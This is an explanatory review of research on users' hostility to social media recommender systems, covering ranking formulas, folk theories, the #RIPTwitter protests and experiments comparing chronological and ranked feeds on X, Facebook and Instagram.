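# User control, explanations and chronological feeds as remedies for hostility to recommender systems

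## Why users come to dislike recommender systems

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of a service, such as posts on X, videos on YouTube or TikTok, songs on Spotify or products in an online shop. Social media services used to show posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first (a chronological feed). Most now open on a ranked feed, in which the software scores each post for the individual user, puts the highest scores first and usually mixes in posts from accounts the user does not follow. The scores depend on personalisation, the use of data about a person's past behaviour to decide what that person sees. According to *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (Smith, Jayne and Burke, 2022), Facebook adopted personalisation in 2009 so that people would keep adding friends without being overwhelmed by their posts.

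Many users dislike recommender systems. They distrust the feed, try to manipulate what it shows them, complain about it to one another and occasionally leave. Designers, researchers and legislators have proposed bringing back the chronological feed, letting people refuse personalisation, giving them buttons for rejecting posts and settings for requesting topics, letting them choose among several algorithms, and explaining the ranking to them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language and to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Whether any of these remedies helps depends on what people are reacting to, beginning with how software assembles a ranked feed.

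### How a ranked feed works

X (Twitter until 2023) is the best-documented example, because the company published much of its recommender code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, traced the 2025 version back from what appears on the screen. When someone opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the person follows and partly from accounts that match a model of the person's interests. Machine-learning models then estimate how the person would react to each post. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, that the person has already seen or that carry a safety flag. The software adds advertisements last.

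The ranking rests on one line of arithmetic, which Li and Gao (2026) write out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The probability is the model's estimate that this user will take a given action on the post, such as liking or replying to it. The weight is a number the company assigns to that action. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. A January 2026 release introduced a new prediction model but still added up the weighted probabilities. In August 2026 the company cut the weight of a reply to 5.0.

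Suppose a service counts three actions and gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a hide (the user clicks to remove the post) −20. Post A mocks a rival football club, and Post B is a neighbour's photograph of a heron.

| | Chance of a like (× 1) | Chance of a reply (× 10) | Chance of a hide (× −20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.21 |

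Post A ranks above Post B because of its replies, although people are half as likely to like it and five times as likely to hide it. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 5, B ranks first, with a score of 0.185 to A's 0.15. If it leaves the reply weight at 10 and raises the penalty for hiding instead, the penalty has to reach about −44 before B overtakes A.

The posts and the people are the same, but somebody at the company has picked a different weight. Li and Gao also distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Because the formula adds everything up, a strong forecast for one reaction can make up for a weak forecast for another. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of reflection because it takes effort to write. That reading is generous, since a reply to the football jab could as easily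 be an insult.

Outsiders can follow the process little further than this. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, a list or a setting that X has not published. For instance, the code contains a factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Its default is 0.75, but X can override that in production and has not released the value in use. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar point about the first release in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Twitter withheld the trained models on privacy grounds, and without them nobody outside the company, whether a specialist with the code or an ordinary user, can work out why a particular post reached a particular person.

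### Algorithmic hate and its four causes

Smith, Jayne and Burke, of the University of Colorado, Boulder, call users' dislike of recommender systems "algorithmic hate". They define it as a "biased assessment of an algorithm which manifests in negative behaviours and attitudes" towards it, a definition adapted from an earlier review of people's aversion to algorithms. "Hate" is a strong word for this, since they include irritation. Their conceptual paper gathers published cases, sorts the causes under four headings and suggests directions for research, but it doesn't test any remedies.

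"Biased" fits poorly with the rest of the argument because two of the four causes are harm and a conflict of interest, and someone who objects to a feed on those grounds may be judging it accurately. "User hostility", meaning dislike, distrust or avoidance of a recommender system, does not imply that the user is right or wrong.

The first cause is lack of knowledge. People who do not know how a feed works may come to believe that it is manipulating them, whether or not anyone intends it to. Smith and colleagues give the example of a 2022 tweet by Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter and told readers that "you are being manipulated by the algorithm in ways you don't realize". Responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on the Digital Services Act included similar complaints. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, analysed the 2,863 responses. In 583 of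 them, respondents found the information about recommendations insufficient, while in 58 they found it at least partly sufficient. Many of the individual citizens wrote of powerlessness, fear or anger; one said the process "scares me a bit, to be honest". But people who answer a consultation on regulating platforms are unlikely to be representative of Europeans, and the question was likely to draw this complaint.

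The second cause is harm. Smith and colleagues cite TikTok, which apologised in 2020 for shadow-banning some LGBTQIA+ posts and hashtags (limiting their reach without telling the people who made them). They add that harm causes hostility only once people notice it. New musicians may never find out that Spotify's recommendations pass them over in favour of famous ones, and so would not resent it. Learning more about recommender systems could therefore make people dislike them more.

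Users also come to dislike recommender systems because platforms' objectives differ from their own. A platform serves advertisers and creators as well as readers, and cannot suit all of them at once. Facebook meant its personalised advertising to please both advertisers and users, yet many users found it irritating and some opted out. The weights in a ranking formula can reflect the same mismatch. According to Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules*, Facebook once scored the "Wow", "Sad" and "Angry" reactions higher than the older "Like", then reversed the policy when its own research found that it was exposing people to a lot of misinformation and clickbait. Twitter's 2023 code, as Narayanan noted for the Knight First Amendment Institute, multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, regardless of whether readers wanted to see them.

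The last cause is users' lack of control. Smith and colleagues describe LGBTQIA+ TikTok users who were careful about which videos they finished because they feared the wrong one would lead the service to mislabel them. When these private tactics fail, some people protest publicly.

### #RIPTwitter and #RIPInstagram

On February 5, 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one, and the hashtag #RIPTwitter spread the same day. In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected the 102,827 English-language tweets, excluding retweets, that 71,171 accounts posted with the hashtag up to February 10. They and their assistants coded about 10,000 by hand and trained a classifier on those to label the rest. Of the hand-coded tweets, 68% were negative about the change, 31% were neutral and fewer than 1% were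 positive.

The report was wrong about what Twitter had planned. Instead of making the change the article described, the company introduced ranking as an optional feature later that month, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. So the protesters were attacking a feed they had never used, and poor recommendations on Twitter cannot have been the cause of the protest.

Their reasons, when they gave any, concerned what Twitter was for. The largest group, 31% of reactions, expressed anger without specifics. Another 13% named something they expected to lose, such as following a match or an earthquake as it happened, and 12% complained that Twitter was copying another platform, often Facebook. Only 1.5% accused the company of chasing money. DeVito and colleagues interpret most of this as violated expectations, since people had a settled idea of the service and the rumour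 threatened it. The 68% is not an estimate of how many Twitter users objected, because a hashtag that begins with "RIP" attracts people who oppose the change. The researchers also found almost no enthusiasm under two hashtags that people use to praise Twitter, but this may be because contented users seldom start campaigns.

Instagram's announcement of a ranked feed set off the hashtag #RIPInstagram. In their paper *#RIPINSTAGRAM*, Skrubbeltrang, Grunnet and Tarp (2017) analysed 8,645 comments from Twitter and Instagram and found four objections: that the algorithm would rule over users, that it violated their autonomy, that it served commercial interests, and that it idolised the mainstream. Grunnet and Tarp titled a shorter account with one user's words, *Your feed is now controlled by a capitalistic, populistic dictatorial algorithm!* Only the complaint about the mainstream is mainly about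 which posts people would see. The others are about who decides and for whose benefit, so a more accurate prediction model would not resolve them.

### Folk theories and irritation

Most people who object to a feed have some idea of how it works. Researchers call a user's informal account of an algorithm a folk theory. DeVito and colleagues found folk theories in 23% of the hand-coded #RIPTwitter tweets. More than two-thirds of those theories were vague, with users seeing the algorithm as an outside force that would somehow spoil things. In the rest, users named a mechanism, predicting that the algorithm would favor popular posts, promote what Twitter liked, or guess at each user's tastes.

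For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited with quotas that roughly matched the US population. Of these, 62.5% did not know that Facebook filtered their News Feed. They had assumed that they missed posts because they scrolled too fast, or because a friend had stopped posting or did not feel close enough to share things with them. The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had posted, next to the part that Facebook had displayed. Participants often reacted first with surprise and then anger, especially when posts from close friends or family were missing. By the end, 21 of the 40 had come to accept the filtering, having seen how much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and other people's chatter. When allowed to change what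 Facebook showed, participants still moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility, but switched only 17% of the posts between shown and hidden.

Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) drew ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users for *First I "like" it, then I hide it*. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) describes three theories that earlier work had found among Facebook users. In the Global Popularity theory, likes and comments determine what appears; in the Narcissus theory, similarity to a friend does; and in the Eye of Providence theory, Facebook sees everything. The middle-aged YouTube viewers in the 2020 study held comparable beliefs, including one about the influence of psychological experts.

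Some folk theories are approving. *Folk theories of algorithms* (Ytre-Arne and Moe, 2020) identified five in open-ended answers to a representative survey of Norwegians: that algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible and exploitative. The approving one, "practical", thus comes from a more representative sample than any hashtag or consultation provides. Feelings seem to be stronger where the feed touches on a person's own life. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) drew on tweets and interviews with 25 Facebook users. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the findings mentions unflattering guesses about who people were, creepy moments when they felt their privacy was violated, and unwanted memories that Facebook showed them again.

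For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held design workshops with 21 people who reported depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants believed that companies knew their feeds were addictive and used every interaction to hold attention. This belief affected how they responded to offers of help. When a platform displayed a message suggesting a break, one participant found it "very patronizing because it was from the platform", while another welcomed a similar message from a creator. The sample was small and mostly young, white and female, so the study cannot show how widespread this distrust is. It does suggest that users may resist a remedy if a company they distrust designs and announces it.

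Smith and colleagues describe how a wrong theory leads to irritation. A person forms a theory (say, that commenting counts for more than liking), acts on it to get a better feed, and sees no improvement. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) offers a reason why these theories are so often wrong. People predict an algorithm well when they have access to an account of it that is short enough to use and fits its behaviour. Social media feeds rarely meet all these conditions, so people settle for less accurate theories based on the features they can see, mostly likes and comments. They also hold several incompatible theories at the same time. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (2021), DeVito studied LGBTQ+ users and found that people must keep revising their theories as platforms change. Anyone who had correctly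 worked out that replies dominated X's ranking in 2023 needed a new theory by the end of August 2026.

### Which remedy answers which cause

Each of the proposed remedies makes sense as a reply to one or two of the four causes.

| Remedy | Cause it aims at | The idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Mismatched objectives; lack of knowledge | Time order has no weights for a company to set, and anyone can state the rule |
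| Opting out of personalisation | Lack of control; harm from the use of personal data | The service stops using the person's behaviour to choose items |
| "Not interested" and similar buttons | Mismatched objectives; lack of control | The user can report a dislike that clicks and viewing time miss |
| Sliders, topic lists, written instructions | Mismatched objectives; lack of control | The user says what they want (a stated preference), so the software has less to infer |
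| Choice among algorithms | Lack of control; mismatched objectives | The user decides whose ranking rule applies |
| Explanations | Lack of knowledge | An accurate account replaces the folk theory |

Of the reasons users dislike recommender systems, harm is the one these remedies address least well. A setting in a viewer's app does little for a creator whose posts the service has quietly demoted. Smith and colleagues also have doubts about how well the remedies address the other reasons. Telling people how a system works may put them off it if they dislike what they learn. It may also put them off if they see the system make mistakes, a reaction psychologists call algorithm aversion. Users need enough information to choose well among extra settings, but too much overwhelms them. Letting users choose among algorithms from competing providers would take power away from the platforms, and Smith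 and colleagues do not expect platforms to give it up without regulation.

### Attitudes, satisfaction, engagement and retention

Studies use four different measures of whether a remedy works, and the answer depends on the measure. Attitudes cover whether people like and trust the recommender and how far they feel able to influence it (their perceived control, which may differ from their actual control). Satisfaction is how content they are with what the service gives them. Engagement is recorded activity, such as time spent, clicks, likes and replies. Retention is whether people are still using the service weeks or months later. Researchers measure attitudes and satisfaction by asking people, and engagement and retention mostly from the service's logs.

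These four things are distinct, though DeVito and colleagues borrow a theory that connects three of them. The theory is that a product that meets expectations satisfies people, and satisfied people go on using it. That may well be true on average, but each link needs its own evidence. In the #RIPTwitter data, 9% of reactions were resigned, and some of those users talked of finding another platform. The tweets record attitudes, but they don't show how many people left.

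After learning about Facebook's News Feed filter, most respondents in a study by Eslami and colleagues changed how they used the site, though most were no less satisfied with it. The researchers wrote to their 40 participants two to six months after interviewing them, and 30 replied. Satisfaction with the News Feed had stayed the same or risen for 24 and fallen for six. But 83% said they had changed how they used Facebook, many by switching to the time-ordered view or liking posts more deliberately, and participants felt more in control overall. Three used Facebook less, including one who stopped altogether because, she wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to". A survey that asked only about satisfaction would have missed these changes.

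Engagement is the measure most likely to mislead, since people also react to posts they strongly dislike. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared 715 X users' answers to a questionnaire about their values with the posts in their ranked feeds and in their feeds of followed accounts. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the ranked feed than posts that matched them. Users engaged more with posts they disagreed with, and the ranking formula counted that as interest. A participant in Milton and colleagues' workshops said that platforms cannot distinguish watching something from "being satisfied or enraged by it".

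Engagement doesn't determine retention either. Someone can watch videos until two in the morning and delete the app a month later, while someone else uses it for ten minutes a day for years. Economists describe the first person's conflict between impulse and considered judgement with models of inconsistent preferences. Average time spent can also rise because users leave. Suppose 100 users spend an average of 30 minutes a day on a service, with 20 spending 10 minutes each and 80 spending 35. If a change drives off the 20 light users, average time per active user rises to 35 minutes, which looks like an improvement. Retention is also a poor measure of whether people like a service. Milton and colleagues point out that for many people with mental illness, social media is the best source of support they have, so leaving is hardly an option, however much they resent the feed.

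Interviews and hashtags also cannot isolate the effect of a remedy. Eslami and colleagues had no comparison group, and they asked people whether they had changed their habits "in light of what you learned in our study", which nudges people towards yes. A field experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning users of a real service to different versions of it. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so a later gap larger than chance would explain is caused by the different versions. Twitter ran such an experiment for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) explains that it included about 5% of accounts, divided into a treatment group with the ranked timeline and a control group without it.

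Some participants in feed experiments switch out of the feed they were assigned. Suppose 1,000 people get a chronological feed, 1,000 keep the ranked one, and 400 of the first group switch back the same day. If the chronological feed cuts daily use by 20 minutes among the 600 who keep it, and the 400 carry on as before, average use in the whole group falls by 12 minutes. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as assigned, including people who did not comply. Comparing only the 600 with the control group would be misleading because they chose to keep the chronological feed. They probably disliked ranked feeds more than most to begin with, so the comparison would mix the effect of the feed with differences between the people. The 12-minute figure is also closer to what a company or regulator would see after changing the default, the setting for users who make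 no choice, because some of those users would change it back.

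## What a chronological feed shows that a ranked feed does not

A chronological feed uses an algorithm that sorts posts by time, although people who want this kind of feed back often call it a feed without an algorithm. Two Australian media researchers, Angus and Nagappa, describe the algorithm as "exceptionally simple" in *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*.

Which posts a feed includes matters as much as how it orders them. Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one usually removes both the ranking and the posts from accounts the user does not follow, though a service could make either change without the other.

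In the earlier example, a joke about a rival football club competed with a neighbour's photograph of a heron for first place. The user might follow the neighbour but not the person who posted the joke. The joke would then disappear if the service removed strangers' posts and kept its scores. If the service instead kept strangers' posts and dropped the ranking, both posts would stay, with the newer one first.

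| | Followed accounts only | Posts from anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | The usual chronological feed, such as X's "Following" timeline in late 2023 | A public stream of everybody's latest posts |
| Highest predicted score first | Facebook's News Feed around 2015 | X's "For You" timeline |

Laws and studies often treat putting posts in chronological order and showing only followed accounts as one change. The Australian government's plan, as Hutchinson (2026) describes it in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*, could return users to a chronological timeline of the people and pages they follow, which would do both. The European Union's rule requires an option without profiling, but that option doesn't have to be chronological or limited to followed accounts. A platform could presumably comply by showing everyone the same popular posts, including posts from strangers.

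A person who is tired of viral videos from strangers could be quite happy with a ranked feed of accounts they follow. The Facebook users who were upset in 2015 to find close friends' posts missing had a different problem, because Facebook was ranking and filtering posts from the accounts they had chosen.

### Friends, publishers and posting volume

A weakness of sorting by time is that an account's share of the feed equals its share of the posts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, based much of his case against chronological feeds on this in September 2026, while Australia was consulting on its plan. He told Australian journalists that such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. In *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, Schoon (2026) quotes him from a report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster: "Creators get drowned out, and then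 your friends get drowned out even more".

A few accounts that post often can supply most of the posts in a chronological feed. Suppose a user follows 10 publishers that each post 30 times a day and 190 friends who each post once every two days. The publishers produce 300 posts a day and the friends produce 95, so friends make up 95% of the accounts the user follows but only 24% of the posts.

Nobody is likely to read all 395 posts. If posts arrive evenly through the day and the user reads the newest 50, those 50 go back about three hours and include about 12 from friends. A user who opens the app after dinner won't see what a friend posted at breakfast. Mosseri also said that people miss more content in a chronological feed. He must mean content they would have cared about, because any feed that shows 50 of the 395 posts leaves out the other 345.

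But the result depends on a rule that the service is free to change. Suppose it limits how many posts each account can place in the feed per day, and no friend posts more than once a day:

| Rule | Posts from friends | Posts from publishers | Friends' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post, newest first | 95 | 300 | 24% |
| At most five posts per account per day | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| At most one post per account per day | 95 | 10 | 90% |

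The limit is the same for everyone and needs no predictions or personal data. It raises friends' share of the feed from 24% to 90%. So Mosseri's argument is a good one against the crudest chronological feed, but it doesn't apply to a slightly less crude one.

The limit has drawbacks. If the service keeps only each account's newest post, publishers still cluster near the top, because an account that posts every 48 minutes always has a recent post. The first 50 posts would then include 10 from publishers and 40 from friends, so friends' share would be 80% rather than 90%. The user would also lose minute-by-minute coverage of a match or an earthquake, one of the #RIPTwitter protesters' greatest fears. A service could exempt accounts that the user picks, but that would add another setting.

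Mosseri's claim also compares two feeds, but the example covers only the chronological one. For this user, friends get a smaller share of the chronological feed only if they fill more than 24% of the ranked one. A ranked feed can give friends' posts extra weight or replace them with strangers' videos. The protection Mosseri describes comes from the weights, which Instagram sets.

Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, accepts that a feed in time order fills with posts from whoever posts most, but blames Instagram for teaching professional accounts to post in bulk by rewarding it in the ranking. That may be true, but the habit would continue in time order, because each new post goes to the top and gives these accounts a new reason to post often. If the ten publishers doubled their output, friends' share would fall from 24% to 14%, whereas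 under the one-post limit it would stay at 90%.

Chronological feeds can also be hard to keep up with. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has generally favoured chronological timelines. Its own research, according to Angus and Nagappa, found that people struggled to keep up with their feeds as they followed more accounts. Newcomers, who weren't yet following anyone, could find the network empty. Showing them strangers' posts solves this second problem, which is one legitimate reason for a service to include such posts.

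### How ranked posts made Twitter users feel

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the same people's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts from their ranked timeline, while the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Many people took part more than once, so the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, the two feeds in a pair shared only 2.35 of their ten posts.

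Participants then rated all the posts in random order. For each post, they judged what the author was feeling, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. The figures below are the ranked feed's average minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary from one person's chronological feed to another's.

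| | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How far the reader wanted such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations means that the average ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. By the same calculation, people wanted the posts in the average ranked feed more than those in about 52% of the chronological ones, where 50% would mean no difference. Twitter's model at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement for every post, but people wanted the posts it picked only very slightly more than the latest ones from accounts they followed. When the posts were about politics, people preferred the chronological selection.

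The largest effect was on anger, but ranked posts also left readers sadder, more anxious and happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because they expected platforms to keep ranking changes that bring people back, and pleasant feelings should do that. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. Ranked posts were also more partisan and more often hostile to the other political side (0.24 standard deviations in each case), and readers thought a little worse of that side after seeing them. Labels from GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results for the posts.

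The comparison changes both whose posts appear and how they are ordered, so it does not show whether the anger came from strangers' posts or from the ranking. A third set of posts, from followed accounts but in ranked order, would have helped to separate the two. Years of ranking also shape the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and people who post learn to write what the ranking spreads. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey, and rating twenty posts one by one is more deliberate than scrolling past them.

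Milli and colleagues also ranked posts by people's stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted posts like it, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. Most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties against hostile posts instead greatly reduced the hostility without narrowing the feed to the reader's own side.

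This exploratory exercise had very few posts to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already selected about half of them. Still, it suggests that a feed built on people's own wishes may not show them a wide range of views. A chronological feed has a similar limitation, since people choose whom to follow.

### News in X's two timelines

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied 243 American X users in late 2023. For the first week, a browser extension only recorded what people saw. It then locked each person into the ranked "For You" timeline for one week and the chronological "Following" timeline for another, in random order. In all, it collected 846,494 posts.

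The chronological feed contained far more news. Of the posts people saw in the chronological week, 3.26% linked to a news site, against 0.94% in the ranked week. Participants saw about 30 more news posts, although they loaded some 700 fewer posts overall. One likely reason is that the ranking pushed down posts with links to other sites, as X's published code suggested. People who follow journalists or newspapers to read their articles were therefore missing some of those articles in the ranked feed, and the chronological feed restored them.

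The chronological feed showed users news closer to what they already believed. The researchers measured this by multiplying a number for the user's politics by a number for the outlet's, so that higher scores mean more agreement. An "extremely liberal" user (−3) reading a *New York Times* link (−8.13) scores about +24, while a "slightly conservative" user (+1) reading the same link scores about −8. The chronological feed scored significantly higher than the ranked one. It also carried news from slightly more extreme outlets, by 1.2 points on a scale where the *New York Times* is about 8 points from the centre and the right-wing site Newsmax about 21. The paper's summary describes the ranked feed's news as slightly more reliable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

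Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite on agreement and extremity, partly because of earlier audits that used artificial accounts. Their explanation is that people agree more with news shared by accounts they chose to follow than with news X selects for them. If so, most of the difference comes from removing posts by accounts the user doesn't follow. The 2026 study of 715 X users' values is consistent with this, since it found that X was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values. Whether the greater agreement is a drawback of the chronological feed depends on why someone disliked the ranked one. Someone tired of arguments may want a feed they agree with more, but someone worried about bias may not notice that the chronological feed leans further toward their own views.

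These results may be compatible with the Twitter audit, which found the ranked feed more partisan and hostile, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues scored the outlets behind news links, which made up about 1% of the ranked feed. In the audit, Milli and colleagues asked readers about whole posts, most of which presumably linked to no news site. An angry post with no link would therefore count toward hostility only in the audit, and X's ranked feed could contain both moderate news sources and many angry posts. X also changed a good deal between February and the end of 2023, so changes in its ranking may explain part of the difference.

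Participants were about equally satisfied with the two feeds, rating their experience of X 3.23 on a five-point scale in the chronological week and 3.21 in the ranked week. They gave a higher rating, 3.38, in the first week, when they could use either feed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people disliked losing the choice, and 43% of participants had used both timelines that week. This is plausible, but the unrestricted week always came first, so three weeks of surveys and an intrusive browser extension could also have caused the decline.

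In the first week's recordings, two-thirds of the posts people saw came from parts of X outside both timelines, such as profiles and communities. Even a perfect chronological feed would therefore have determined at most a third of what they saw. The sample covers only desktop browsing, and phone users may behave differently.

### Simulated users

An audit studies a network that already exists, while a simulation lets researchers change the feed and watch a network form under the new rule. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 users, each a language model playing a character drawn from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a random user could write a post, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and the strangers' posts with the most reposts were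 more likely to appear.

Their "chronological" version changed only the half of the feed that came from strangers, ordering it by time instead of popularity. Because it still showed posts from strangers, it was far from what most people mean by a chronological feed. Averaged over five runs, followers were spread much more evenly across accounts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 when one account has nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The most-followed account had about 203 followers under the original rule and 56 under the new one, while the average stayed at 6.9. Popular posts no longer got the extra exposure that would have made them even more popular.

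In the original version, about 92% of follows linked users of the same party, and a chronological feed did not reduce this political sorting. It also increased the influence of more extreme users relative to moderate ones. Larooij and Törnberg speculate that extreme posts stand out more when the rest of the feed is unfiltered.

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. Here, showing users what others have already reposted concentrates attention, and removing that rule reduces the concentration. Researchers can also test rules that no company would try on its customers, and can run the same simulation five times. As Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge, it cannot show whether people would enjoy the result, because the simulated users don't experience the service and never get bored and leave. The political findings need particular caution because language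 models are trained on a lot of text about how partisans behave online and may reproduce the stereotype. Two other models produced the same pattern in the basic version, but they were trained on much the same kind of text.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a larger simulation, in which 13,835 agents reacted to real posts from X. The simulation tested three ways of getting users to engage with verified news: adding more of it, moving it up the feed and attaching cues from celebrities. Moving it up worked best, which suggests that the order of a feed can matter more than how much of something it contains. The effects of adding more news were similar in direction and size to those in a similar study of people. That comparison covered only the added news, so the finding about order rests on the agents alone.

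## What happened when users were switched to chronological feeds

In a 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds on social media, 26% preferred ranked ones and 28% picked neither (*Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*). Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred ranked feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

The preference for time order also depended strongly on age. In *Feed social* (2026), written for the Italian news channel Sky TG24, the journalist Gianluca De Feo discusses the poll and suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. People who already like ranked feeds may also spend more time on social media because of them, or ranking may keep people scrolling whether they like it or not. Respondents to such a question also have to compare a feed they see every day with one they may not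 have used for years.

Experimenters have dealt with this last problem by moving people from one feed to the other and recording what they did.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of studies around the US presidential election of November 2020. In one of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users of each service to keep the ranked feed or to see the newest posts first for three months.

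*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how the researchers recruited participants. In August 2020, adult American users saw a survey invitation at the top of their feeds. Those who accepted could answer five surveys, share records of their activity on the service and let the researchers track what they did elsewhere online. They could withdraw at any time.

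For a companion experiment with the same comparison group, Facebook advertised the research to 14.6 million users, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. The comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American who used it at least monthly. Guess and colleagues weighted their results so that the participants resembled American users in predicted ideology, number of friends, political pages followed and days active, among other things. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, and people who volunteer for research on Facebook may well like it more than people who don't.

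The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both services. They also liked, commented and reshared less. (Iyer puts the fall in time at 73%, which looks like a slip, because 73% is the amount by which the comparison group exceeded the average user.)

Some of that time went to rival apps. Over the three-month study, use of TikTok rose by 36%, or 2.19 hours (about a minute and a half a day), and use of YouTube rose by 20%, or 5.63 hours (just under four minutes a day). Both services are built around recommendations, so some people replaced one company's ranking with another's.

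Spending less time on a chronological feed doesn't necessarily mean that users disliked it. A feed of followed accounts in time order ends when the reader reaches posts they recognise from last time. Logs of time spent don't distinguish users who were bored from those who complain that Instagram takes up their evenings and might see the reduction as the main benefit.

The posts people saw also changed, in ways that would please some critics of ranked feeds and dismay others. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, while more content came from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. But on both services people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, whose share on Facebook rose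 by more than two-thirds.

Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would make people less polarised, both in their positions on issues and in their feelings about the other party. They also expected people to know less about the campaign and take less part in politics. After three months they found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

Iyer reports several explanations that the researchers offered. Three months may be too short to change political attitudes, and the United States in an election year may not resemble other places. The friends and pages that participants followed were also still using ranked feeds, so ranking still influenced what those friends saw and shared. Milli and colleagues make the related point that when an experimenter changes the feed for a small group, everybody else keeps writing the kind of post that ranking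 rewards, and participants see those posts in their chronological feeds.

None of these predictions was about whether people would like the feed. Guess and colleagues designed the experiment to study politics, not to find out whether people with a chronological feed were more satisfied with Facebook, trusted it more or felt more in control of what it showed them.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

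Meta repeatedly changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, which Guess and colleagues did not report in their paper. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that five social scientists raised concerns about the study in a letter published on September 26, 2024, in *Science*, the journal that had published it.

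An experiment of this kind compares a chronological feed with a ranked one, so the measured effect can grow because either feed changes. In an invented example, untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of the posts in the ranked feed and 5% in the chronological one, so switching raises their share by a quarter. If the company then takes emergency steps that cut their share of the ranked feed to 3%, switching raises it by two-thirds, although the chronological feed has not changed. Anyone who quotes the finding on untrustworthy sources as a general fact about chronological feeds is assuming that the company took no such steps.

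*Science* published a formal correction ten weeks later, on December 6, 2024, under the original title, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, 2024).

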